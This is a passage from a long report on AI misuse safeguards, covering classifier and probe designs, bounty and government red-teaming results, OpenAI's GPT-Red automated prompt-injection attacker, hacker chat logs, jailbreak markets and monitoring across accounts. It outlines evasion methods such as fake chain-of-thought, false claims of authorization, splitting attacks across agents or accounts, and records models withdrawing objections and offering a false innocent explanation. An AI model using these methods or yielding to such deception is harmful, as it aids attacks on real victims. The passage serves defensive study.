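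The first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second. If the second reads only a tenth of the traffic, the two together use 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second on everything. The first stage accounts for more than three quarters of that total, so any further saving had to come from there. With newer models and other efficiencies included, the two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier.

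The system was about as robust, with five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. No participant in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a good deal of effort.

### Reading the model's activations

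The third repair made the first stage almost free. At every token, a linear probe multiplies each of the main model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = W · ψ + b

Here ψ is the list of activations, W is the list of weights and b is a constant. A standard formula turns z into a probability of harm. The main model has already computed ψ, so the probe needs only one multiplication and one addition per activation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

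A probe this simple is also easily misled, and ordinary training suits it badly. If two conversations begin with the same harmless chemistry question and one later turns to weapons, the shared opening is labelled harmful in one and harmless in the other, because each label applies to the whole conversation. Training then pushes the probe towards a score of 50% for the harmless opening.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word could not trigger an alarm. They also weighted each position in the training penalty according to its averaged score, z̄:

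weight of position t = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

The sum covers all positions s in the exchange, and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. They set τ to 1, so a position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The innocent opening therefore hardly affects the training, while a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange incurs a heavy penalty. This matches how the system works in practice, since one alarm is enough to interrupt an answer.

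The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, all by people whose attacks were not in the training data. About 1.4% of attacks got past it. It did better than the smaller of the two separate classifiers and nearly as well as the larger, but it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions.

Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's worked better than using either alone or averaging the scores of the two separate classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. These results are direct evidence that adding a different kind of signal to a moderation system can reduce shared blind spots, even when both parts learn from the same examples.

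Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a shorter account for general readers, adds that a model's internal state is much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. The 7,000 stored exchanges can't confirm this because nobody wrote them with the probe in mind, so testing the claim took another round of human attacks.

### The combined system

In the final version, the probe scores everything Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate exchange classifier. The system then takes a weighted average of the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and blocks the answer if the result is too high. The table compares the four designs, with cost shown relative to the separate input and output classifiers. The last column gives the share of real traffic each system refused.

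| System | Cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Worked on all eight questions | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.050% |

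The cost reduction is the best supported of these results. The final system costs about 40 times less than the single exchange classifier and nearly 30 times less than the original pair. According to Anthropic, it adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Cost is therefore no longer a good reason for a company not to use this kind of filter, at least if it controls the model and can read its activations.

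The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic in December 2025. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of early 2025. Most of that drop came before the redesign, when an updated pair of separate classifiers cut the rate to 0.073%. The final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. These rates cover all traffic, and the rate for working chemists and biologists is probably much higher.

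The evidence for robustness is encouraging but thin. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no jailbreak that drew even half-detailed answers to all eight questions. If the final system had the same rate of high-risk vulnerabilities as the original pair, that many attempts would produce about 3.7 on average, but would still produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

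The campaigns also differed in ways that make the rates hard to compare. The classifiers guarded different models. Before the last two campaigns, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their grading lists, and raised the top reward to $35,000. Those changes should have helped the attackers, so the later systems may be somewhat better than their rates suggest.

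### What counts as universal

Whether attackers found a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. Sharma and colleagues define one as a method that works on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain". Cunningham and colleagues cite that definition but write "a majority of target queries". In the headline results, however, a jailbreak counts as universal only if it gets a sufficiently detailed answer to every question. The one high-risk vulnerability in the final system worked on at least six of eight questions, which is a majority.

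Willison objected to the standard as soon as the first results appeared. He argued that a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps in the protection. Anthropic's ten-step arithmetic implies a reply, which is that a novice who gets stuck at one step has not built a weapon. This is reasonable for someone who knows nothing, but a trained chemist may need help with only two or three steps, so a partial jailbreak could be enough. The same issue affects later claims, such as Anthropic's statement, which Willison noted in 2026, that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos.

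The choice of questions also matters. In the prototype campaign, four reports succeeded on the hardest of the ten questions and more than thirty on the easiest. With eight questions, swapping a hard question for an easy one could turn a near miss into a universal jailbreak. All the questions concerned weapons of mass destruction, so the results are weak evidence about the classifiers that Anthropic later put on Claude Fable 5 to block help with hacking, where many more requests are dual use.

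### The hours behind a null result

A campaign that finds no universal jailbreak can still set a likely minimum on the effort needed to find one. If testers found universal jailbreaks at random but at a constant average rate, 1,736 hours without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate higher than about one every 580 hours. That is more than 14 weeks of full-time work for one person. This much work would deter a bored teenager and most criminals, but not a well-funded group with a year to work on it.

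Even this limit applies only to attackers like those who took part. The contest paid $55,000 for about 3,700 hours, or roughly $15 an hour, and all of it went to four winners. Many skilled security researchers can earn far more elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have found stronger attacks with sufficient incentives, particularly since they could collect a payout once their answers had half the detail of an unguarded model's. A state weapons programme or a terrorist group has reasons to keep trying that a $35,000 prize can't reproduce.

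Tests of the two-stage system show how much the choice of attackers can matter. Bounty hunters sent it 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts with automated tools then found more than one. The final system has a better record than the two-stage one, but that record comes from the same kind of bounty programme, with about a third as many queries.

Anthropic chose the questions, wrote the definitions, ran the grader and decided what to publish. It published some embarrassing results, including the four jailbreaks that beat its first design on every question. But a company has less reason than an outsider to choose the test its own product is most likely to fail. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that American and British government testers, who had access to classifier scores and design documents,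 attacked successive versions and found several universal jailbreaks, one of which led the company to restructure its safeguards.

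## Repeated tests by governments and automated attackers

Government testers broke several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, but those tests covered only one company's system. Measuring whether jailbreaks in general are getting harder to find requires attacking many models over several years and recording how much work it takes to break each one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, comes closest to doing this. It has studied more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023, and its work includes attacking their safeguards.

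### From ten minutes to seven hours

By December 2025, when AISI published its first overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they had tried to break. The report found that the jailbroken systems' forbidden answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. These jailbreaks therefore avoided most of the loss of ability that Cunningham and colleagues measured with some disguised attacks.

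The amount of work had increased, though. In one test, an expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak a model for biological misuse. In another, on a model released six months later, it took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute counted the expert's time until a single attack got the model to comply with a high share of the harmful requests its developer had trained it to refuse. The two attacks worked about equally well. The tests do not show how dangerous the models' compliance was, because they do not show whether the answers were correct or whether a novice could have used them.

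Two models are too few to show a trend. The expert broke the first model in ten minutes by finding and applying a weakness that was already public, and spent seven hours developing a new jailbreak for the second. If the first developer had fixed that one weakness, its model might also have taken hours to break. The institute doesn't name the models or their developers. If different companies built them, the gap may reflect one company taking more care rather than the field improving over six months.

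Luck also affects how long a search takes. If each figure comes from a single search, and a jailbreak is equally likely to turn up at any moment, the 90% confidence interval for the true ratio between the average times runs from about 2 to about 800. The second model was probably harder to break, but the 40-fold figure is not a sound basis for projections. Two more such increases would bring the time to 11,200 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI claims an increase only for certain models and kinds of request.

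The timed tests may also understate how long an equally skilled outsider would need, because the experts may have had help from the developer. OpenAI, for example, has described giving the institute's testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some safeguards so that the testers could attack others separately.

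### Strong and weak safeguards at the same time

The institute found that basic jailbreaks anyone could look up worked on some recent models, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. It attributes the difference mainly to how much each company had invested in defences and which models it had chosen to protect. A model could also be hard to jailbreak for biology but much easier for other subjects. An added moderation model may cover only one subject, and a subject with few harmless uses is easier to block without annoying customers. Some models answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak.

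Making a model more capable does not seem to make it much safer. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, the set of science questions, with how often attacks from a public contest succeeded against those models. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can process a language or code that its moderation model can't. This is a practical example of the gap in computing power that Ball and colleagues studied.

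In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI reports attacking four leading models under identical conditions to compare the cost of reliably getting their help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can choose the weaker models, so improvements at Anthropic and OpenAI reduce the danger only where those companies' models can do something harmful that the others can't. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard consists entirely of defences that some developers already use, which suggests that much of the gap comes from companies not adopting known methods.

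### Tests of the 2026 models

Claude Fable 5 may have ended the institute's run of successes. Penligent, a security company, reports Anthropic's statement of 12 June 2026 that government, private and in-house testers, including the institute, had attacked the model for thousands of hours before release. According to the statement, none had found a universal jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* adds that the institute had made progress towards a jailbreak during initial testing. Both accounts can be true, because testers can make progress without finishing before release.

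Narrower jailbreaks still existed. 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI, tests each new model with every attack that has worked before. By June 2026 it had counted 11 jailbreaks for Fable 5, and it said of its experience with successive models, "The door keeps closing. It just never latches." The count does not contradict Anthropic's statement, which concerned only universal jailbreaks. 0DIN also has a commercial interest in people continuing to look for jailbreaks.

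The layers of a system do not always improve together. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. But Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model offered to vetted users, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In longer conversations it did about as well as its predecessor. The model itself had therefore become slightly worse at handling single harmful requests, while the classifiers around Fable still protected against the worst uses.

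Anthropic kept this arrangement for Fable 5.2 in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company can offer Fable to everyone because of its cybersecurity and biology safeguards. A jailbreak of these safeguards can be very valuable to an attacker. When its classifiers are working, Fable 5 passes cyber requests to the older Opus 4.8. It performed about as well as that model on cyber tests, but Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored far higher on tests such as exploit development.

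At OpenAI, the main model has improved more clearly, though the evidence comes from the company's own tests. GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real traffic and from human red-teamers, and it refused fewer harmless requests.

### What automation changes

In February 2026, AISI reported an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once a program can search for jailbreaks, hours of expert work become a poor measure of a safeguard's strength. The attacker pays for computing and queries instead of skilled labour, and can run many searches at once. A search that takes 700 hours on one machine would take seven hours on a hundred machines if the work divides evenly.

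Developers can automate the search too. To look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, OpenAI used computing equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years. OpenAI planned to continue the automated attacks after release, and says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, introduces a fix and tests again.

Automation may help the developer more than the attacker. A developer that attacks its own model before release has all the advantages of a laboratory attacker, and can use internal scores to see which attacks come close to succeeding. But the developer also has to repair the weaknesses it finds without harming ordinary use, and repairing them is harder to automate than finding them.

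### How GPT-Red learns to attack

OpenAI has used AI to attack its own models for years. *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (MIT Technology Review, 2023) described how OpenAI used other chatbots to look for ways to break ChatGPT, and how a new jailbreak still appeared after every fix. In a later project, OpenAI used GPT-4 Turbo to generate forbidden requests and trained a separate model to trick ChatGPT into answering them. OpenAI's moderation models helped determine which attempts earned a reward.

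GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, uses far more computing power, about as much as some of the company's largest post-training runs (training after a model's initial learning from text). It focuses mainly on prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the training as self-play, in which an attacker and a varied group of defending models learn at the same time.

Each round takes place in a simulated task. The task's rules specify what GPT-Red controls, such as part of a file, a web page or an email, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red writes an attack, sees how the defender responds and tries again. It earns a reward for causing a genuine failure. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original task, since otherwise it could win by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, so GPT-Red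 has to find new attacks.

OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. It had used earlier versions in the same way for each production model since GPT-5.3. The company keeps GPT-Red internal because outsiders could use it to attack other systems.

To test GPT-Red on unfamiliar tasks, OpenAI rebuilt a public contest in which people had attacked AI agents with planted text. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. These percentages don't adjust for the number of attempts, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) points out that GPT-Red can run far more attacks than any human team, so much of its advantage may come from making more attempts. But in a separate test of ten scenarios, GPT-Red also got a coding agent to leak data in more scenarios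 than GPT-5.5, which had instructions to attack but no special training, and GPT-Red used less text.

GPT-Red also successfully attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a close simulation and then attacked the real agent, which cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered another item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancelled a customer's order. By contrast, few of the attacks that Jain and colleagues replayed on other models worked. Attacks evidently transfer more easily when they are developed on an accurate copy of the target, which is a reason for developers to keep the details of their safeguards private.

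The models trained against these attacks became much harder to attack successfully. An early version of GPT-Red discovered an attack called fake chain-of-thought, which exploits a model's tendency to trust text that resembles its own reasoning. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol failed on only 0.05% of all GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, it failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI also found no loss of ordinary abilities in Sol and no general tendency to refuse legitimate requests.

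The 0.05% failure rate is one failure in 2,000 attempts, and an automated attacker could make that many quickly. The rate also measures Sol's resistance to GPT-Red, the attacker that had supplied its training examples. OpenAI ran the test in environments it had kept out of training, so Sol did not merely memorize particular tasks, but a different attacker may use methods that GPT-Red does not.

Resistance to prompt injection also doesn't guarantee resistance to jailbreaks. Sol, which withstood nearly all of GPT-Red's direct injections, refused only 59% of the requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests. The two tests differ in difficulty, so the results aren't directly comparable. But a model can learn to ignore instructions from the wrong source and still be too willing to help a user who asks for something harmful. OpenAI could reward an automated attacker for drawing out forbidden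 answers, as its earlier project did, but judging whether an answer is harmful is harder than checking whether an agent changed a price.

### An ever longer list

Jasmine Cui, an independent researcher, objects that training a model on successful attacks amounts to giving it a list of things it shouldn't do, and no list is complete (*A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, MIT Technology Review, 2026). Cui compares the method to making Bart Simpson write a hundred times that he will behave, after which he misbehaves anyway.

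The objection rests on experiments by Cui, Charles Ye and colleagues. Because a language model receives instructions, web pages and its own earlier reasoning as one stream of text, developers add tags that mark where each part comes from. When the researchers swapped the tags, the models' internal treatment of the text hardly changed, because the models classified its source mostly by style and wording. An attacker can therefore give text the authority of a trusted source by imitating that source's style. Cui and Ye argue that more training on examples cannot fully remove this weakness.

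GPT-Red's results answer part of the objection. Cui's team had found much the same weakness that GPT-Red's fake chain-of-thought attacks exploit, and OpenAI's training reduced the success of those attacks by at least 90%. If Sol had learned only a list of exact prompts, it would have done badly on new attacks in unfamiliar environments. A learned defence can cover variations that nobody wrote down, and self-play keeps widening the range of examples without people having to think of them.

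But making imitation less successful doesn't by itself give the model a reliable way to tell who is speaking. The models in the published experiments dated from 2025, so the results don't show how much of the confusion remains in Sol. Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, told the magazine that training and monitoring have made leading models much harder to prompt-inject, but that this may not be enough for highly sensitive uses. His view seems the fairest reading of the evidence so far. Cui's argument gives good reason to expect further attacks, but it doesn't show that they will stay as easy to find.

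### Time to bypass and time to respond

If new attacks will keep coming, a developer can judge its defences by two measures that AI Village proposed. Time to bypass is the work needed to find a jailbreak that gets past the current safeguards. Time to respond is how long that jailbreak keeps working before the developer detects and fixes it. The institute's 40-fold result concerns only time to bypass.

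Suppose that experts attack a safeguard around the clock, one at a time, and find a jailbreak after every ten hours of work. The developer repairs it, and they start again. If B is the time to bypass and R is the time to respond, the safeguard is open for this share of the time:

share of time open = R / (B + R)

If each repair takes one hour, the safeguard is open 1/11 of the time, or about 9%, and attackers do ten hours of work for every hour of access. If each repair takes 30 days (720 hours), the safeguard is open 720/730 of the time, or about 99%, and attackers do about 50 seconds of work for every hour of access.

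If a developer takes a month to repair each bypass, a filter that takes 40 times longer to bypass may achieve little. Going from ten minutes to seven hours would reduce the share of time the system is open to attack only from nearly 100% to 99%. If repairs took an hour, the same change would reduce that share from 86% to 12.5%. A developer that responds slowly therefore gains little from a somewhat stronger filter until it also repairs bypasses faster.

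The calculation assumes that the developer notices each jailbreak. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret can delay the response for a long time, and a repair that stops only the reported version may leave the model exposed to other versions. For example, the success rate Anthropic published for its June repair of Fable 5 covers only the reported technique.

Automated attackers let anyone who has them bypass safeguards faster. Developers can also use them to respond faster, by generating variations of a new jailbreak to train against, but they still have to check that the repaired classifier doesn't block too many harmless requests.

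Developers can't patch copies of a model that other people have downloaded, so flaws in those copies can remain indefinitely. AISI therefore sees safeguards on the leading closed models as a way to get an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. This period has been shrinking for hacking abilities. In July 2026, AISI found that the best recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

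## Records of attacks on live services

Red-teamers look for weaknesses in safeguards because somebody has paid or challenged them to. People who misuse a live service only want the model's answer, so they take the easiest route to it. Researchers learn about these people from the prompts they post, the files they leave exposed, the tools they advertise and the accounts that developers detect.

### The first year of shared prompts

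In *Do Anything Now*, Shen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets. They classed 1,405 of these as jailbreaks and sorted them by similarity into 131 groups. Twenty-eight accounts kept improving their jailbreaks for more than 100 days. Over the year, sharing moved from discussion forums towards prompt-sharing websites.

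Shen and colleagues tested the jailbreaks on six models with 107,250 prompts covering 13 kinds of forbidden request. Five jailbreaks succeeded about 95% of the time against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of the five still worked when the researchers tried it, although it had been online for more than 240 days and OpenAI could have read it at any point in that time. Without such a test, time online is a poor measure of a jailbreak's useful life, because a prompt can stay on a website long after it stops working.

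An OpenAI update in November 2023 made most of the jailbreaks much less effective. Rewording part of a prompt restored much of its effectiveness, as expected from David C's argument about endless rephrasings.

The study also tested three separate moderation tools, including OpenAI's own. Each lowered the average success rate by less than ten percentage points. That is a bad result for AI moderation in 2023, but it is partly unfair because the forbidden requests included legal and financial advice, which the tools were not designed to block.

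### What hackers typed

A more recent record comes from hackers' own machines. AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor log what the user types, and Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, collected many of these logs for *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026). The hackers had exposed the files online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

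Talos found that most of the time the hacker claimed to have permission, and the model complied. None of the disguises were sophisticated. Some hackers said they owned the target, and others described the work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find its flaws. One fraudster wrote the claim into the model's stored memory so that it would apply to every later session.

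Few of these people needed the kind of jailbreak that Anthropic pays bounty hunters to find. Their requests were mostly dual use, and they lied about their purpose. A moderation model can't check a user's claim to have permission, and if it blocked everyone who made that claim, it would also block professionals who do have permission. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that the models "are in a tough spot" because they have to support people who do this work for a living.

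In one set of logs, an operator was sending real emails to old addresses to see which still worked, using a database of tens of millions of records. The model objected that people on a shopping company's list had never signed up to the site named in the emails, and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator replied that the addresses belonged to the site's former users, and the model withdrew its objection. It also suggested an innocent explanation of its own for the names of the datasets, which the project's files contradicted. Talos found public complaints from 2009 to 2011 that the site had harvested its users' address books. A judge that looked for outside evidence, or just compared the operator's claim with the files, would have had good reason to doubt the claim.

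Talos gives figures for individual cases:

| Operator | Activity in the records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| French-speaking credential thief | 9,180 target hosts | Data from 54 targets |
| Builder of tools to flood websites with traffic | Control of nearly 2,000 Android TVs | Model built the basic tool, then resisted improving it |
| Brazilian Portuguese-speaking security tester | 64 sessions, more than 500 commands run by the model | About 1.9 million passwords tried in one attack, no login |
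| Chinese-speaking operator | Two sessions, more than 4,200 actions by the model | Access to live-camera recordings, failed attempt to take over a server |
| Spanish-speaking operator | An AI agent attacking Telegram apps | A database of more than 1,300 users, after a switch to an uncensored model |

The models did sometimes refuse. In the Brazilian case, the model declined to attack a production website without written authorization or to make a fake login form. In other sessions with the same operator, it helped with password attacks after a short statement such as "my own server", so a refusal in one conversation evidently had little effect on the next.

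These logs can't be used to calculate an attack success rate because Talos does not give the total number of logs or hackers, or count how often each method worked. People who leave their files exposed are probably more careless than average, and those who gave up after a few refusals would have left little to find. Some of the work was also legitimate. One user had more than 40 findings from what appeared to be an authorized bug bounty, with a list of off-limits systems.

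The logs are also weak evidence about the strictest classifiers, because Talos mostly doesn't identify the model or its safeguards. They are much better evidence about attackers' motives and effort. A false claim of permission was often enough for ordinary hacking, so a classifier that resists elaborate disguises would not have helped unless it also handled dual-use requests differently. Checking the identity of professionals, as OpenAI does, addresses this weakness more directly than a better text classifier could.

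### A jailbreak as a product

On 31 March 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal known as Trim posted a tutorial on a Russian-language forum about bypassing the safeguards of Claude Opus models. On 21 June, Trim offered to sell an automated tool that relied on jailbroken Claude to find weaknesses in websites. Mascellino (2026) reports the case in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, based on research by Cato CTRL, the research unit of Cato Networks.

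According to Trim's advertisement, a customer could name a website and have a report in under ten minutes. The customer would not need to know any jailbreak, or even know that one was involved. As with a jailbreak posted for free, many people can use one person's work. But a seller loses income when the jailbreak stops working, and so has a reason to replace it after each patch.

Accounts were cheap too. Trim reported paying a reseller on Telegram $4 for a Claude access key. At that price, the attacker in the earlier example would pay $80 for the 20 accounts needed if each is banned after 50 tries, and $1,336 for the 334 needed if each is banned after three. The higher cost would discourage somebody who was only curious, but a business could recover it from customers. Some of the hackers in the Talos logs appeared to be using stolen company accounts, which cost them nothing and are harder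 to close without disrupting the company.

Selling a jailbreak can make it easier to detect. If every copy of a product sends the model similar instructions, the model's developer can identify one customer and then search its own traffic for the others. An investigator can also become a customer, and Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers.

Nobody has shown how big this market is. Trim's claim that one method worked in 90% of attempts comes from a post promoting the methods, and Mascellino gives no sales figures. Cato describes the case as the leading edge of a broader trend, but Cato sells network security, and the case involves only one seller. The case does show that somebody could go from a tutorial to an advertised product in under three months.

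### Repairs that did not last

In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, described two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' models with almost identical wording. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight affected services for the first, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and seven for the second. The first, called Inception, exploits the models' tendency to continue a fictional scenario.

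Most attacks that Jain and colleagues developed against one model failed on others. The two CERT jailbreaks probably worked on more models because they relied on behavior that most chat models learn, while Jain's attackers had tailored each attack to a particular defender. The CERT notice is discouraging for a company that hopes to avoid shared weaknesses by buying its moderation model from a competitor, since the competitor's model may have learned the same behavior.

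According to the notice, various vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. It includes a statement only from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which classed the problem as a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in its system's architecture. The notice lists the status of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and X as unknown. Notices about ordinary software usually name the version that contains the fix so that customers can check whether they have it, but customers of these AI services had nothing comparable to check.

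David Kuszmar, the researcher who reported Inception, continued to look for jailbreaks. In *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Kuszmar (2026) described several that worked on nearly all major language models, and called for slower deployment, more transparency and large-scale safety research. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report of 5 December, two of Kuszmar's seven jailbreaks had worked on Claude, and Anthropic had marked them "resolved" after Kuszmar reported them. A few days before Anthropic's stock-market listing, Kuszmar retried Inception with identical prompts and found Claude still vulnerable. Kuszmar says Anthropic did not answer emails about it.

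This is one person's account of a dispute with a company. If it is accurate, the failure is more basic than those in the laboratory tests, because the attacker reused the same prompts without changing them. Kuszmar argues that even the crudest blacklist would have caught them, which is a fair point about exact repeats. Anthropic may have fixed the model it had at the time and then released another with the same weakness. OpenAI and 0DIN try old jailbreaks on each new model because this can happen.

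How serious the lapse is depends on what Claude would reveal. CERT considered the two jailbreaks of low severity on their own, and a jailbreak that produces a drug recipe may still fail against classifiers that guard only against weapons of mass destruction. But Kuszmar's answers from various models included advice on enriching uranium for weapons, which is the kind of content those classifiers are meant to block.

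### What an account's history reveals

A single exchange often contains too little evidence for any judge, however capable. In two cases, the evidence lay in the difference between an earlier message and a later one. The builder of the flooding tool in the Talos logs first claimed to be testing protection for a home network. The Android TVs came up only later, after the model had already written the basic tool. The Brazilian tester acknowledged that one internet address did not belong to the target, but later tested passwords against it.

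Hephaestus, an attack toolkit that Talos also studied, split the work of an intrusion among more than a dozen AI agents and 15 written playbooks. No agent had the whole objective, so each request looked fairly innocent. Its operators broke into a series of organizations, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that a model had objected. Someone reading all the requests together would have seen the search for targets, the use of leaked passwords and the attempts to keep access.

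Developers have caught state-backed hackers using their models. *You're a Red Teamer, Claude* (Tangermann) describes a campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which Chinese hackers used Claude against banks and governments. They divided the attack into harmless-looking tasks and told the model that it worked for a legitimate security firm. Within ten days of detecting the campaign, Anthropic had banned the accounts, warned the affected organizations and contacted the authorities. That was quick for an investigation, but organizations had already been attacked. Google watched a suspected Chinese state-linked group consult Gemini at several stages of an intrusion, from researching targets and phishing to moving through the victim's network and taking data out, though a student or a defender might ask any one of the same questions.

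Weak signals can add up over many messages. Suppose a classifier flags 5% of an attacker's messages as slightly suspicious and 1% of an ordinary user's. The developer can learn very little from one flag, but over 100 messages the attacker has about a 74% chance of collecting at least four flags, and the ordinary user has about a 2% chance.

The developer still couldn't use this rule to close accounts automatically. If 100 of 100,000 users are attackers, the rule would flag 74 of them along with about 1,800 ordinary users, so only 4% of the flagged accounts would be attackers'. Many of the others would belong to security professionals, whose messages resemble an attacker's. People or a more careful AI would have to review each case. The New York Times' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) reports that experts consider this kind of monitoring flawed because companies must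 track so much activity worldwide and are wary of barring legitimate users.

An attacker can also shorten each account's history by spreading messages across several accounts. If the same 100 messages come from ten accounts, ten from each, the chance that any account collects four flags falls from 74% to about 1%. At Trim's price, the ten accounts would cost $40. Sun and colleagues proved a more general version of this result for accounts that a company can't link. In practice, a company may be able to link accounts through payment details, shared files or similar wording, but a careful attacker will try to vary these too.

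### Models with no moderation

Attackers who can't get past a developer's safeguards can use a different model. The Spanish-speaking operator in the Talos logs spent a long time trying to persuade a model that kept refusing, then switched to an uncensored one, which complied. Trim's tutorial also recommended other models, including Kimi and GLM-5, for requests that Claude refused.

Users can download an open-weight model and run it themselves, which leaves the model's own safety training as the only safeguard. The New York Times describes a tool that removes that training with very little effort. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the newspaper that this had been very complicated a year earlier. "Now you can just do it from your phone," he said.

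This limits what moderation of the leading closed models can achieve. Blocking a harmful task on those models mainly inconveniences the attacker if an open model can already do it well. When only the newest closed models can do the task, their safeguards provide the adaptation buffer that AISI describes.

Yet most of the hackers in the Talos logs were using closed models. Some may have needed the extra ability, and others may have found a ready-made service easier than running their own model. They may also have had no reason to leave, since claiming to have permission usually worked. If closed services became much stricter, more hackers would probably switch to running their own models, and a fall in misuse on closed services would then overstate the reduction in harm.

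### Attacks that nobody counts

Even a complete list of banned accounts would not show how common attacks are. A developer that bans 1,000 accounts may have caught 90% of about 1,100 used for attacks, or 1% of 100,000. If it bans twice as many the next year, attacks may have doubled or its detection may have improved. The number of banned accounts can also exceed the number of attackers, because one person can hold dozens of accounts.

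Public jailbreak claims have the opposite bias because they over-represent people who want attention. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), for example, repeats a claim that someone had bypassed Claude Fable 5's restrictions soon after its release. Criminals with a working method have a strong reason to keep it secret, and those who run an open model at home leave no record with any company.

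Developers could estimate the total number of misused accounts, including undetected ones, by comparing two ways of finding them. Suppose account reviews find 60 misused accounts and reports from victims or researchers identify 40, with 12 on both lists. The reviews caught 12 of the 40 reported accounts, or 30%. If they also caught 30% of all misused accounts, the 60 they found imply a total of about 200. But if both methods tend to find the same careless attackers, as seems likely, the true number is higher. The estimate also leaves out misuse of other companies' models.

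## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest models on the market, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. After Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that got past its safeguards, the US government responded by placing the model under export controls, and by Friday night nobody could use it. It returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Few people dispute that Amazon's method worked, but they disagree about whether it gave an attacker anything useful, and there was no agreed way to decide that.

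### From launch to withdrawal

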